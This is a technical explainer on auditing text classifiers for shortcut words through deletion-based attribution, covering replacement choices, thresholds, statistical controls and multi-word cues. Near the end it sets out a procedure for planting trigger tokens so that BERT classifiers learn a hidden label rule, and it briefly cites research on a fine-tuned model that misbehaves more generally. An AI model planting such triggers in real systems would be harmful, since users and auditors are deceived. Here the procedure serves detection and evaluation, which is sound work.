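Remove-and-retrain evaluation is fairer because the classifiers it tests have learned from texts with missing words, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. It scores every word in the training and test data, removes the top-scoring 10% from each text, trains new classifiers on the shortened texts, and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed words were more useful. Accuracy fell from 92.62% to 74.59% when the words were chosen by deletion, to 76.22% when they were chosen by substitution, and to 89.22% when they were chosen at random.

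The difference between 74.59% and 76.22% has a p-value of 0.037, but it was the only significant result in six such comparisons. If the methods were equally good, six independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about 20% of the time. Both methods clearly find predictive words, and there is little reason to think either is better at it, but deletion takes much less computation. The test is also limited for audits because it measures what new classifiers can learn from the remaining words, which may differ from what the original classifier relied on.

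Deletion also identified the words that people had highlighted as evidence better than substitution did. On long reading-comprehension texts, deletion recovered 29% of the highlighted words, compared with 6% for substitution. This is weak support for using deletion to find shortcuts, since an auditor is looking for words that people would not highlight.

Substitution didn't help partly because deleting a single word lowers accuracy only slightly, as the previous section described. When Pham and colleagues deleted about half the words, accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points. The out-of-distribution objection is therefore much stronger against methods that remove many words at once. LIME is one such method, and filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions consistently improved its results in remove-and-retrain tests.

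### Why substitution hides predictable shortcuts

Pham and colleagues' other explanation is more important for finding shortcuts. BERT's candidates include the original word. If BERT gives that word a probability of q, the formula becomes

a_i = (1 − q) · (f(x) − average prediction for the other candidates)

If BERT gives the original word a probability of q, the score can't exceed 1 − q, however much the classifier depends on that word. BERT's top suggestion was the original word for 49% of words in film reviews and 65% in the reading-comprehension texts. In those cases, it gave the original word an average probability above 0.8, which limits a typical score to less than 0.2. The words in "hot air balloons" are so easy to guess from one another that their scores stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

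To see the effect on a shortcut, add a first name to the toy classifier's example, making it "Steven Spielberg directs a dull, slow film". "Steven" has a weight of zero, so deleting "Spielberg" still lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.731 to 0.119, a drop of 0.612. Now suppose a language model restores "Spielberg" after "Steven" with a probability of 0.98, and the alternatives have no weight in the classifier. The average prediction is

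0.98 × 0.731 + 0.02 × 0.119 = 0.719

and the drop is only 0.012. In log-odds, it shrinks from 3.0 to 0.06. The classifier still predicts "favourable" only because of the name, but the name now looks harmless. Many shortcuts are probably easy to guess in this way, such as surnames, set phrases and the standard wording of disclaimers.

Leaving the original word out of the average restores the full drop of 0.612 in this example. Pham and colleagues reject this fix because the remaining candidates may together have almost no probability, which would make the text implausible again. This is a good argument against replacements like "compressed air balloons", but a weaker one for names, since "Steven Soderbergh directs a dull, slow film" is ordinary English even if BERT gives it a low probability. However, if the classifier has learned to treat other directors' names as praise too, replacing one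 name with another won't lower the prediction, and the auditor will miss the shortcut.

Replacing the whole name works better. Kim and colleagues extend their formula to several words by filling one gap and then using that word to help predict the next. If the language model gave "Steven Spielberg" a probability of 0.01 when both words were missing, the drop would be 0.606. Other clues, such as the title of one of his films, could still make the name easy to guess.

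### Mask tokens and newer models

Most of these results come from BERT and similar models, for which the mask token also works fairly well. Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and compared five ways of removing them. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and with blocked attention. On film reviews, replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deleting them and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. Averaging over proposed words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because plausible words can also be misleading. Kim and colleagues had left out the mask token because classifiers don't see it during fine-tuning, but seeing it in pretraining may be enough.

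Most current large language models were not trained with a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking as valid only if the model was trained on masked contexts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses a mask token with large language models and describes it as a clean baseline.

Results from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, suggest caution about replacing words with placeholder tokens. They kept the 20% of tokens that an importance method ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the top-ranked tokens beat the random ones 59.8% of the time when the rest were deleted, but only about 13% of the time when the rest were replaced with unknown-word or padding tokens. The replacements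 disrupted the model so badly that the test was useless.

They also compared deletion with replacing the deleted words with words from other texts, using seven language models that included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the success rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, it was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. These are extreme cases. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and the choice of method changed the conclusion about the importance scores in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task.

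Replacing the numbers that represent a word can be worse still. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that filling a text passage with an average of the model's token representations lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was filled. On average, the probability of each answer token fell by a factor of about 5.5. With blank tokens, it fell by a factor of about 1.03 (0.03 nats).

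Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure that can detect the imbalance between classes that Harbecke and Alt described. It compares the share of texts assigned to each class before and after removing random words:

missingness bias = Σ_c p′_c · ln(p′_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of class c for intact texts and p′_c its share for the altered ones. If the shares go from 50/50 to 60/40, the bias is 0.020, and if they stay the same it is zero. An auditor can calculate this after deleting one random word from each text. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by adding a linear correction to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions for altered texts match the original ones. In an audit, this could also hide some of the effect of a real shortcut.

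Basu and Chakraborty removed about 80% of the tokens, and Sridhar and colleagues removed up to 90%, so neither team repeated the single-word comparison from "Double Trouble" on newer models. Plain deletion of one word is still used on newer models. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes single words from a model's context and measures how its prediction of a later word changes.

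Hase and colleagues suggest changing the training instead. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. But it produces a different classifier, and an audit usually concerns the one already in use. The added copies might even strengthen shortcuts, because a fragment that keeps "Spielberg" and loses "excellent" is still labelled "favourable".

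### Which replacement to use

Closing the gap is the best choice for a first pass through single words. It takes little compute, works with any classifier, and doesn't hide the effect of predictable words. Deleting a few commas and other neutral words from the same texts, separately for each predicted class, shows how much of a drop might come from damage to the text alone.

If deleting a suspect word leaves a broken sentence, the auditor should repeat the test, replacing the word instead of deleting it. For BERT and similar models, the replacement can be the mask token. For models trained without a mask token, a neutral phrase is safer, such as "the director" for "Spielberg". *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) uses a language model to write such replacements, which resemble the label-preserving edits covered later. If both tests give a large drop,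 broken grammar is unlikely to be the cause. If they disagree, the auditor should report both figures, as Basu and Chakraborty recommend.

When testing names and set phrases as units, the auditor should avoid any average that includes the original words. Averaging over proposed replacements is more useful for comparing a word with its likely alternatives, or for tests that remove many words at once. Replacing a word with zeros or an average representation has no clear advantage for text.

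Comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, need to use the same replacement throughout. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends this, because otherwise a change of replacement could be mistaken for a change in the model.

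## Deciding when one word dominates a prediction

Once an auditor has measured the drop for every word in a text, three figures help to decide whether one word dominates:

- whether deleting the word changes the predicted class
- the gap between its log-odds drop and the next largest, ignoring signs
- its share of the total, meaning the sum of all the log-odds drops in the text, again ignoring signs

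For the name "Spielberg" in the two toy reviews, they come out as follows.

| Measure | "dull, slow" sentence | "excellent and moving" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion changes the class | Yes | No |
| Gap to the next word | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of the total | 3.0 of 5.0 (60%) | 3.0 of 7.0 (43%) |

The name dominates the first prediction on every measure. In the second sentence, deleting the name still causes the largest drop, but deleting "excellent" causes one nearly as large, and the prediction stays the same without the name. A reasonable working definition is that a word dominates if deleting it flips the prediction or if it accounts for more than half of the total drop.

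Each measure can mislead. If a text's score is barely above zero, deleting a word with a weight of 0.2 may flip the prediction, though the word hardly matters. The share can understate a word's importance in long texts, where many tiny drops add up. If the "dull, slow" review also had 300 neutral words with drops of 0.02 each, they would add 6.0 to the total and cut the name's share from 60% to 27%. Leaving out drops too small to distinguish from noise avoids this.

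Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, used two measures to compare methods of ranking words by importance. The first is the percentage of test texts whose prediction changes when the top-ranked word is removed. The second is the average fraction of words that must be removed, starting from the top of the ranking, before the prediction changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, treats a low score on the first measure as a sign that the top-ranked word was not decisive. If the auditor ranks words by deletion drop and there are only two classes, the first measure is also the percentage of texts whose prediction can be changed by deleting a single word, because if any single deletion changes the prediction, deleting the word with the largest drop does too.

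### Setting a threshold

There is no standard threshold for dominance, but an auditor can find out how large a drop must be to count as meaningful.

In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) deleted each of about 18,500 words in turn, retrained classifiers of US Supreme Court opinions after every deletion, and recorded the change in F1. Because he retrained each time, his results don't show how much a finished classifier depends on a word. But an auditor can use his method for setting a threshold. He repeated the measurement for more than 1,100 words per task, dividing the training opinions differently. He estimated the error from how much the runs disagreed on the 300 most common words, then kept only the words whose removal raised F1 by more than that error, which was about one word in 200.

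Repeating a deletion on a finished classifier normally gives exactly the same drop, so repetition can't show whether the drop is unusually large. The auditor can instead compare it with the drops from deleting control words, which can be the same neutral words deleted to check for damage to the text. The threshold could be the drop that only 1% of control deletions exceed. The auditor should set it before looking at the suspect words, to avoid choosing a threshold that keeps the interesting ones.

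### From single texts to a list of suspect words

An auditor usually has to identify which words a classifier relies on in general. For each word, the auditor records the number of texts containing it, the average log-odds drop from deleting it, and the flip rate (the share of those texts in which the deletion changes the predicted class).

The average drop can understate a word's effect because positive and negative drops cancel. Suppose 200 reviews mention Spielberg and the toy classifier calls 150 of them favourable and 50 unfavourable. The drop for the predicted class is 3.0 in the first group and −3.0 in the second, so the average is only 1.5. With 100 reviews in each group, the average would be zero, although the name has the same effect in every review. Averaging separately for each predicted class avoids this cancellation.

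The flip rate depends on the texts as well as the word. Deleting "Spielberg" from the toy classifier's input flips a favourable prediction only if the original score was between 0 and 3.0, so the flip rate will be high in a collection of lukewarm reviews and low in a collection of raves. A few borderline texts can account for many flips. On one of Dickinson's two tasks, the 78 words that passed the threshold together changed 2,890 classifications, but these involved only 330 different opinions, an average of almost nine changes per opinion. Adding up the flips would greatly overstate the number of texts affected.

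### Why rare words rise to the top

If the auditor sorts the list by flip rate, rare words tend to fill the top places. Suppose deleting a harmless word flips 2% of texts, and 10,000 harmless words each occur in three texts. If the flips are independent, about 12 of these words will flip at least two of their three texts. Each will have a flip rate of 67% or more, which places it above most words the classifier depends on.

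Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) noticed the same problem when they averaged each word's importance over a whole collection (*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*). Some words that appeared only a few times had very high scores by chance.

Chance also affects the training data, and then the classifier's dependence on the word can be real. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, give the example of "definitely", which might happen to occur more often in favourable reviews. They proved that the expected number of such accidental correlations is at least

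V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1)

where V is the number of uninformative words, D is the number of training texts, p is the highest frequency of any of those words, γ is how strong the correlation must be to count, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As p gets smaller, σ grows and so does the number of accidents.

Suppose 10,000 words have no connection to the label, and each training text containing one is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, like a coin toss. If each word occurs in 10 training texts, about 1,700 of the words will be at least twice as common in favourable texts as in unfavourable ones. If each occurs in 100, only about four will be. A classifier that learned one of the 1,700 chance associations would have a real shortcut, but an auditor with only three texts containing the word could not tell it from a chance result in the audit.

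If the definition of a correlated word is loose, many words will meet it by chance. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that decide whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those examples had the same label. By this definition, 27% of the 58,230 words were biased. A word that is unrelated to the label and occurs in exactly three examples would qualify about as often, because those three examples only need to share a label. But chance doesn't fully explain the result, because it would favour the more common label, and more than twice as many biased words were associated with the less common one.

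### Safeguards against chance

Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of each word's importance and subtract a penalty of λ/log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 5.8 for a word seen once and 0.9 for a word seen 100 times. This removes most rare words from the top of the list, but the choice of λ is arbitrary. The top 50 words for λ = 4 shared 78% with the top 50 for λ = 6 and only 56% with the top 50 for λ = 10.

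A minimum count is simpler, and a statistical test can handle the words that remain. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, provide a test for correlations between words and labels that takes account of both frequency and strength:

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. They applied the test to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with three equally common labels. They tested 28,000 words, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. A word that occurs 20 times must have the same label about 86% of the time to count as correlated with that label, while 41% is enough for a word that occurs 1,000 times.

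*CKBP v2* (2023) applies the same test to a dataset of everyday knowledge, ignoring words that occur fewer than 20 times. The test flags 83 of 3,852 words.

The formula also works for flip rates, with p̂ as the word's flip rate and p₀ as the rate for control words. When the expected number of flips is below about five, an exact binomial test is safer than the normal approximation behind z.

Control words should be about as common as the suspect word, because rarity itself can raise importance. *TAME* (2026) searches for the training tokens that lead a language model fine-tuned on medical advice to misbehave more generally. Its importance scores correlated at 0.68 with how unpredictable each token was. Words of unwarranted assurance, such as "perfectly" and "fine", seemed unusually important, but in Qwen, one of the two models tested, rarity explained most of the effect.

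Deleting the control words from the same texts as the suspect words also accounts for differences in length and in how close each text is to the boundary between classes. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) tested three models that jointly sorted Reddit posts into four mental-health categories, using 98 posts where the joint answer was correct although one model was wrong. Deleting the five words that most separated the correct models from the mistaken one left the joint answer correct in 41.8% of posts, compared with 88.4% after deleting five random words.

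In the same experiment, deleting five words that all three models had scored as highly important left the answer correct in 85.7% of posts. This was not significantly different from random deletion (p = 0.22). Without the random deletions for comparison, a 14% failure rate might have looked like evidence that these words were decisive.

*J-Miner* (2026), which extracts simple rules from fine-tuned language models, also compares its deletions with matched random ones. Deletions based on the rules moved the classifier's log-odds in the predicted direction more often than random deletions did. The difference ranged from 6.7 to 21.5 percentage points across six tasks, and every 95% interval was above zero.

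### A worked case

Suppose an auditor has 200 reviews that mention Spielberg and that a neural classifier classifies as favourable. Deleting the name flips the prediction for 46 of them, a flip rate of 23%. If the reviews are a random sample, the 95% interval is about 18% to 29%. Three flips in 13 reviews would also give a rate of 23%, but with an interval of about 8% to 50%. Auditors should therefore report the number of texts with every rate.

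The auditor also deletes a control word from each review, chosen to be about as common as "Spielberg", such as a character's name. This flips four reviews, or 2%. Three of the four also flip when "Spielberg" is deleted, so 43 reviews flip only when "Spielberg" is deleted and one flips only when the control word is. If both deletions were equally likely to cause a flip, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 5 × 10⁻¹². Had the auditor tested 1,000 words, the Bonferroni correction would raise this to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still negligible.

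The classifier clearly depends on the name, which dominates at least 23% of these predictions. In the other 77%, the rest of the review is enough to keep the prediction favourable, though in some of them the name may still account for more than half of the total.

The auditor should then repeat the measurement on new reviews, because words at the top of a ranking are there partly by chance. In Dickinson's ideology task, the F1 gains from removing each of the 78 selected words separately added up to 0.107. Removing all 78 together raised F1 by 0.008 on the same training opinions and by 0.002 on opinions set aside beforehand (95% interval −0.012 to 0.017). Most of the drop from 0.107 to 0.002 came from counting the same borderline opinions repeatedly in the sum, and the rest came from gains that did not carry over to the opinions set aside.

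The new texts should not include near-duplicates of the old ones. In the mental-health collection, which included automatically altered copies of posts, 29% of the posts in a randomly chosen test set were near-duplicates of training posts. Replicating a result on such a set would partly repeat the original measurement.

### Short texts

One word dominates a short text more easily because the text contains less other evidence. In the review "Terrible film", "terrible" could account for the whole total. If ten words contribute equally, each has a share of 10%, and with 200 words the share is 0.5%. Auditors should therefore compare flip rates and shares only between texts of similar length. *J-Miner* leaves out texts in which the deletion would remove at least half the words.

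Du and colleagues ranked words by their contributions using LIME, a method that deletes many words at once. Biased words ranked among the top four about 80% of the time in two test sets and 68% in a third. But the question pairs were short, averaging 9 to 11 words, so a word picked at random from all of them would rank in the top four about 40% of the time.

Requiring a biased word to rank first is a stricter test. For BERT, a biased word ranked first in 24% to 49% of the pairs that contained one, depending on the test set and the label. A random word would rank first about 10% of the time, though the chance that a biased word does is higher in pairs that contain several. This is fairly good evidence that label-correlated words contribute more than others, but in most pairs some other word contributed more.

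Gardner and colleagues gave classifiers single-word inputs and measured the effect on label probabilities. They compared the 50 words most correlated with each label to the 50 least correlated. For SNLI, the classifier gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most correlated words. For RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The words included common ones such as "for" and "near". The individual effects are modest, and a word may behave differently in a full sentence.

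### Dominant words that are good evidence

A classifier that labels "Terrible film" unfavourable because of "terrible" is relying on a relevant word. Wang and colleagues asked people to judge the ten most important words for a classifier of film-review sentences. None was a shortcut, and the list included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". One of the top ten words was a shortcut for Yelp reviews, and seven were for Amazon kitchen products, including brand names such as "Cuisinart". A high rank is a reason to examine a word, but the proportion of high-ranked words that turn out to be shortcuts varies greatly between datasets.

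*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) flags every token whose importance is above the 75th percentile for its text as "potentially spurious", then trains the classifier to rely less on those tokens. This flags about five tokens in every 20-token review, even if the classifier depends on only one of them or on none in particular. The method doesn't check whether an important word is a legitimate sign of sentiment, so it would flag "excellent" as readily as "Spielberg".

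They also tried flagging tokens at random. On the hardest test, which applied a classifier trained on reviews to tweets, the F1 gap between reviews and tweets was 0.244 with the importance scores and 0.261 with random flagging. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the two versions were nearly equal on the other three tests. The top quarter of tokens by importance may be a useful training signal, but it is not a list of shortcuts.

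A classifier can also rely on questionable words when none of them dominates. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news with a word-count classifier. The words with the largest weights included "said", "video", "getty" and weekday names, which have little to do with whether a story is true. Removing the top ten words lowered F1 only from 0.981 to 0.976, and removing the top 1,000 still left it at 0.926.

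## Finding the shortcuts that single deletions miss

A word with a deletion drop of zero can still be part of a shortcut. Suppose a film-review classifier starts from a score of −2 and adds 5 if the review contains "Steven" or "Spielberg" or both. No other word affects the score. These are the results for "Steven Spielberg directs a dull, slow film":

| Deleted | Score | Probability of "favourable" | Drop |
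|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.953 | |
| Steven | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Spielberg | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Any other single word | 3 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Steven and Spielberg | −2 | 0.119 | 0.834 |

The prediction depends entirely on the name, yet deleting any one word gives a drop of zero. Measuring the drop in log-odds solves the saturation problem but not this one, because the log-odds stay at 3.0 whichever word the auditor deletes.

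### Redundant words

Brom and Weigang (2026) found a real case of this in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. They tested short Portuguese commands on Laya, an open-weight model that chooses among options the user lists in each request. Laya classified "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário" ("notify me about the events in my calendar") as a request to set a calendar entry, with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. In a question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" alone accounted for 0.995 of the 0.997 probability. The model was almost certain both times, so an auditor can't tell from a high probability whether the evidence is redundant.

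*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the effect on questions about long documents that state the same fact in more than one place. When the researchers covered the passage listed as evidence but left a copy elsewhere, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they covered every copy.

Shortcut words are probably often redundant too. A review that names Spielberg may also mention his film titles and the actors he often works with. If the classifier has learned to treat all of these as signs of a positive review, deleting any one of them can leave its prediction unchanged.

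### Phrases and word order

Some cues consist of several words in a fixed order. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) note in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that BERT classifiers of film reviews learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In a blog post with the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example of "7 out of 10", which produces a favourable prediction even if the rest of the review is rewritten to be unfavourable.

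Suppose the toy classifier adds 5 to the log-odds only when those four words appear in that order. Deleting any one of them lowers the log-odds by 5, so an auditor reading that one review would notice a problem. But the four drops add up to 20, four times what the phrase contributes, and the auditor couldn't tell from them that the words have an effect only together.

The phrase "7 out of 10" can also be missing from a list of suspect words. If 100 reviews contain "7" and only five use it in a rating, its average drop is 0.25 and its flip rate is at most 5%. Deleting "out" may cause no drop at all if a neural classifier also treats "7 of 10" as a rating, and deleting one mention of the rating may cause none if the review states it twice.

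Deleting words doesn't test whether their order matters. To test that, the auditor can keep all four words of a phrase like "7 out of 10" and rearrange them, for example as "10 out of 7", or scatter them through the review.

### Length, style and topic

A classifier can also respond to a property of the whole text, such as its length. Suppose favourable reviews in the training data tended to be long, and the classifier's score is 0.02 × (n − 100), where n is the number of words. A review of 250 words gets a score of 3.0 and a probability of 0.953. Deleting any one word lowers the probability by about 0.001, so the auditor sees 250 equal, negligible drops. Cutting the review to 50 words lowers the probability to 0.269.

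Single deletions can also miss shortcuts based on style or topic, because dozens of words may indicate a formal register or show that a review discusses a beer's aroma. The auditor has to change the whole property at once, for example by shortening the text or rewriting it in another register.

Some predictions barely depend on the text and instead reflect a preference for certain options. One run on an empty text can reveal such a preference, which deleting words can't. Brom and Weigang gave Laya an empty text and five options to choose from. Before fine-tuning, it picked the correct option 18% of the time, about as often as guessing would. After fine-tuning on Portuguese commands, it was right 42% of the time, and in 65.7% of cases it picked whichever option had been most common in the training data.

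### Deleting several words at once

For a pair of words i and j, the interaction is

I(i, j) = drop(i and j) − drop(i) − drop(j)

with all the drops in log-odds. For "Steven" and "Spielberg" it is 5 − 0 − 0 = 5, and a positive value like this means the words can stand in for each other. For "7" and "10" in the rating it is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5, which means they need each other. If two words contribute independently, it is zero.

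The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the text.

| Procedure | Runs for n words | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete each word | n | 20 | 200 |
| Run each word alone, and an empty text | n + 1 | 21 | 201 |
| Delete each phrase of two to four words | 3n − 6 | 54 | 594 |
| Delete each pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 190 | 19,900 |
| Input reduction with exact drops | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 210 | 20,100 |
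| Run every subset | 2ⁿ | about a million | about 10⁶⁰ |

Deleting every pair of words in ten thousand reviews of 200 words would take 199 million runs, about a hundred times as many as single deletions. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez measured for small fine-tuned models, that would cost roughly 2,400 to 6,600 dollars. Most pairs aren't worth testing, so an auditor can delete short phrases throughout the text and test only the likeliest of the other pairs, such as names and words that often occur together in the training data.

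Running the classifier on each word alone takes little compute and can reveal possible redundancy. In the toy classifier, an empty text scores −2 and "Steven" alone scores 3, so adding the word to an empty text raises the log-odds by 5, while deleting it from the full sentence leaves them unchanged. A gap in this direction suggests that other words in the text have the same effect. A word that matters only as part of a phrase shows the opposite pattern, because deleting it from the full text lowers the score a lot but the word has no effect alone. One-word texts are unusual inputs, so a gap is a reason to test deleting pairs of words rather than proof of redundancy.

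If the auditor already suspects a family of related words, deleting them all at once takes only one run per text. For Spielberg, the family might include his first name, possessive forms and film titles. But the auditor has to think of every member, because a single one left in the text can keep the classifier's score from dropping at all. As a control, the auditor deletes the same number of neutral words from the same text.

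Random deletion can find redundant words without a list. ContextCite, a method for tracing a language model's output to parts of its input, keeps each part with a probability of one half and runs the model on what remains. After 128 such runs, it fits a linear model that gives each part a weight. In the toy classifier, "Spielberg" makes a difference only in the half of the runs that lack "Steven", so its weight would be about 2.5, compared with zero when it is the only word deleted. With five interchangeable words, each would make a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one run in 16, so its weight would be about 0.3. ContextCite also pushes small weights towards zero, so it might miss a large group of interchangeable words.

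Cheng and colleagues compared ContextCite with deleting one passage at a time. On all eight models, ContextCite's top-ranked passage matched the evidence human annotators had marked more often, by 5 to 16 percentage points, but ContextCite took about twice as long. Single deletion did well when one passage could change the prediction but fell behind on other questions, including those with duplicate evidence. This comparison, too, measured how well the methods find good evidence rather than shortcuts.

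Adding up the drops from single-word deletions is no substitute for deleting the words together. He, Tu and colleagues (2019) tested this on Chinese-to-English translation in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. They ranked words by how much masking each one damaged the translation, then ranked them again using integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. Masking the top word did more damage with the single-word ranking, but masking the top two or more did more damage with the integrated-gradients ranking.

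The gap can be larger when a classifier returns rounded probabilities. Brom and Weigang also tested Jev, a commercial model that reports two decimals, and found that most single deletions left its rounded output unchanged. They then ranked words by single deletion and by Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all subsets of the other words. For each ranking, they deleted words in order of importance and compared how quickly the score fell against every other possible deletion order. On average, the single-deletion ranking came at the 71st to 75th percentile, and the Shapley ranking at the 94th to 96th.

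Calculating Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of a text's words, so Brom and Weigang split commands of more than eight words into eight pieces, which limited the number of runs to 256 per command. For Laya, single words or pieces and pairs of them explained a median of 86–93% of the variation in log-odds across subsets. Testing triples may therefore add little for short texts, though this doesn't show that pairs are enough for a 200-word review.

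### Input reduction

Input reduction removes everything the prediction can do without:

1. Measure the drop for each word still in the text.
2. Delete the word with the smallest drop.
3. If the predicted class changes, put that word back and stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In the toy sentence, deleting any single word at first doesn't lower the log-odds. If the procedure happens to delete "Steven", deleting "Spielberg" would then lower the log-odds by 5.0, so the procedure keeps "Spielberg" to the end. The auditor can then delete "Spielberg" from the full sentence and run the procedure again, which leaves "Steven". The two runs find both words without testing every pair.

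Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced the procedure in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They estimated the drops from gradients to save computation, and reported that this selected the same words as exact deletion. To find the shortest text that kept the prediction, they also used a beam search, which explores several of the least important words at each step.

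On average, questions about a written passage shrank to 2.3 words, questions about an image also to 2.3, and the second sentence of a sentence pair to 1.5. In one example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model gave the same answer while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. But people's accuracy on the shortened text fell from 76% to 41% for questions about images, and from 76% to 28% for sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

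Single deletion can expose some of these faults. One passage described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised before the Super Bowl. The question asked about the Broncos, but "Broncos" ranked as its least important word, and the model gave the same answer without it. An auditor could notice this in the first round of deletions, because removing a word that should matter barely lowers the model's confidence.

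Single deletion always starts from the full text, so it misses other faults that appear only after several deletions. A word's importance can also change abruptly as more words are deleted. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after two.

The surviving words are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues attribute their results to overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same, but the questions about passages shrank to 5.0 words instead of 2.3. The word "did" may therefore reflect how the model handles fragments rather than why it answered the original question. Still, some of the patterns seem not to be specific to one network, because reduced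 sentence pairs produced the same prediction in a second network 81.3% of the time.

Before reducing a text, an auditor should check the model's prediction for an empty text. If the model predicts the same class without any words, reduction may never reach a stopping point, and the last word left is weak evidence of a shortcut. After reduction, the auditor should treat the remaining words as candidate shortcuts and delete them together from the full text. If the prediction stays the same, the other words were enough to support it.

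*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that needs less computation to find patterns of several words. The researchers ranked the words once with integrated gradients, then masked them in that order until the prediction changed. They tested RoBERTa on 1,000 sentence pairs and found that the combination of "is" and "always" in the second sentence was a cue for "neutral". In a different dataset, the model predicted "neutral" for 60.8% of the pairs containing this pattern. The method cannot find abstract cues such as the overlap in wording between two sentences.

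### Testing the method with a planted shortcut

If an audit finds nothing, the classifier may have no shortcuts or the method may be unable to detect them. Planting a shortcut helps to tell these apart. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human highlighting of important words cannot. Bastings and colleagues set out the procedure:

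1. Choose tokens that never occur in the data and a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy a random sample of training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and relabel the copies according to the rule. Adding the copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the planted shortcut.
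5. Rank the words with the method under test and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The experiments used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On the planted test texts, the classifiers trained with the shortcut scored 99.7–100%, and those trained without it scored 50%. Nothing else in those texts predicted the new labels, so the first group must have used the planted tokens. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

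They planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token sets the label to 0 and another sets it to 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens set the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens occur together, and whichever comes first sets the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, which discouraged the classifier from relying on one token alone.

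Of the methods Bastings and colleagues tested, LIME with random deletions is the closest to deleting one word at a time, which they did not test. The table gives each method's precision for BERT, which is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked first, or in the top two for the two-token rules. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
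|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from mask tokens | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, inserting unknown-word tokens | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, deleting words | 0.94–1.00 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.58–0.74 |

LIME with deletions was good at finding single tokens but often found only one token of a pair. For the token-in-context rule in long film reviews, an auditor would have had to read, on average, the top 96 words in LIME's ranking to find both tokens, compared with the top two when words were ranked by the size of the gradient.

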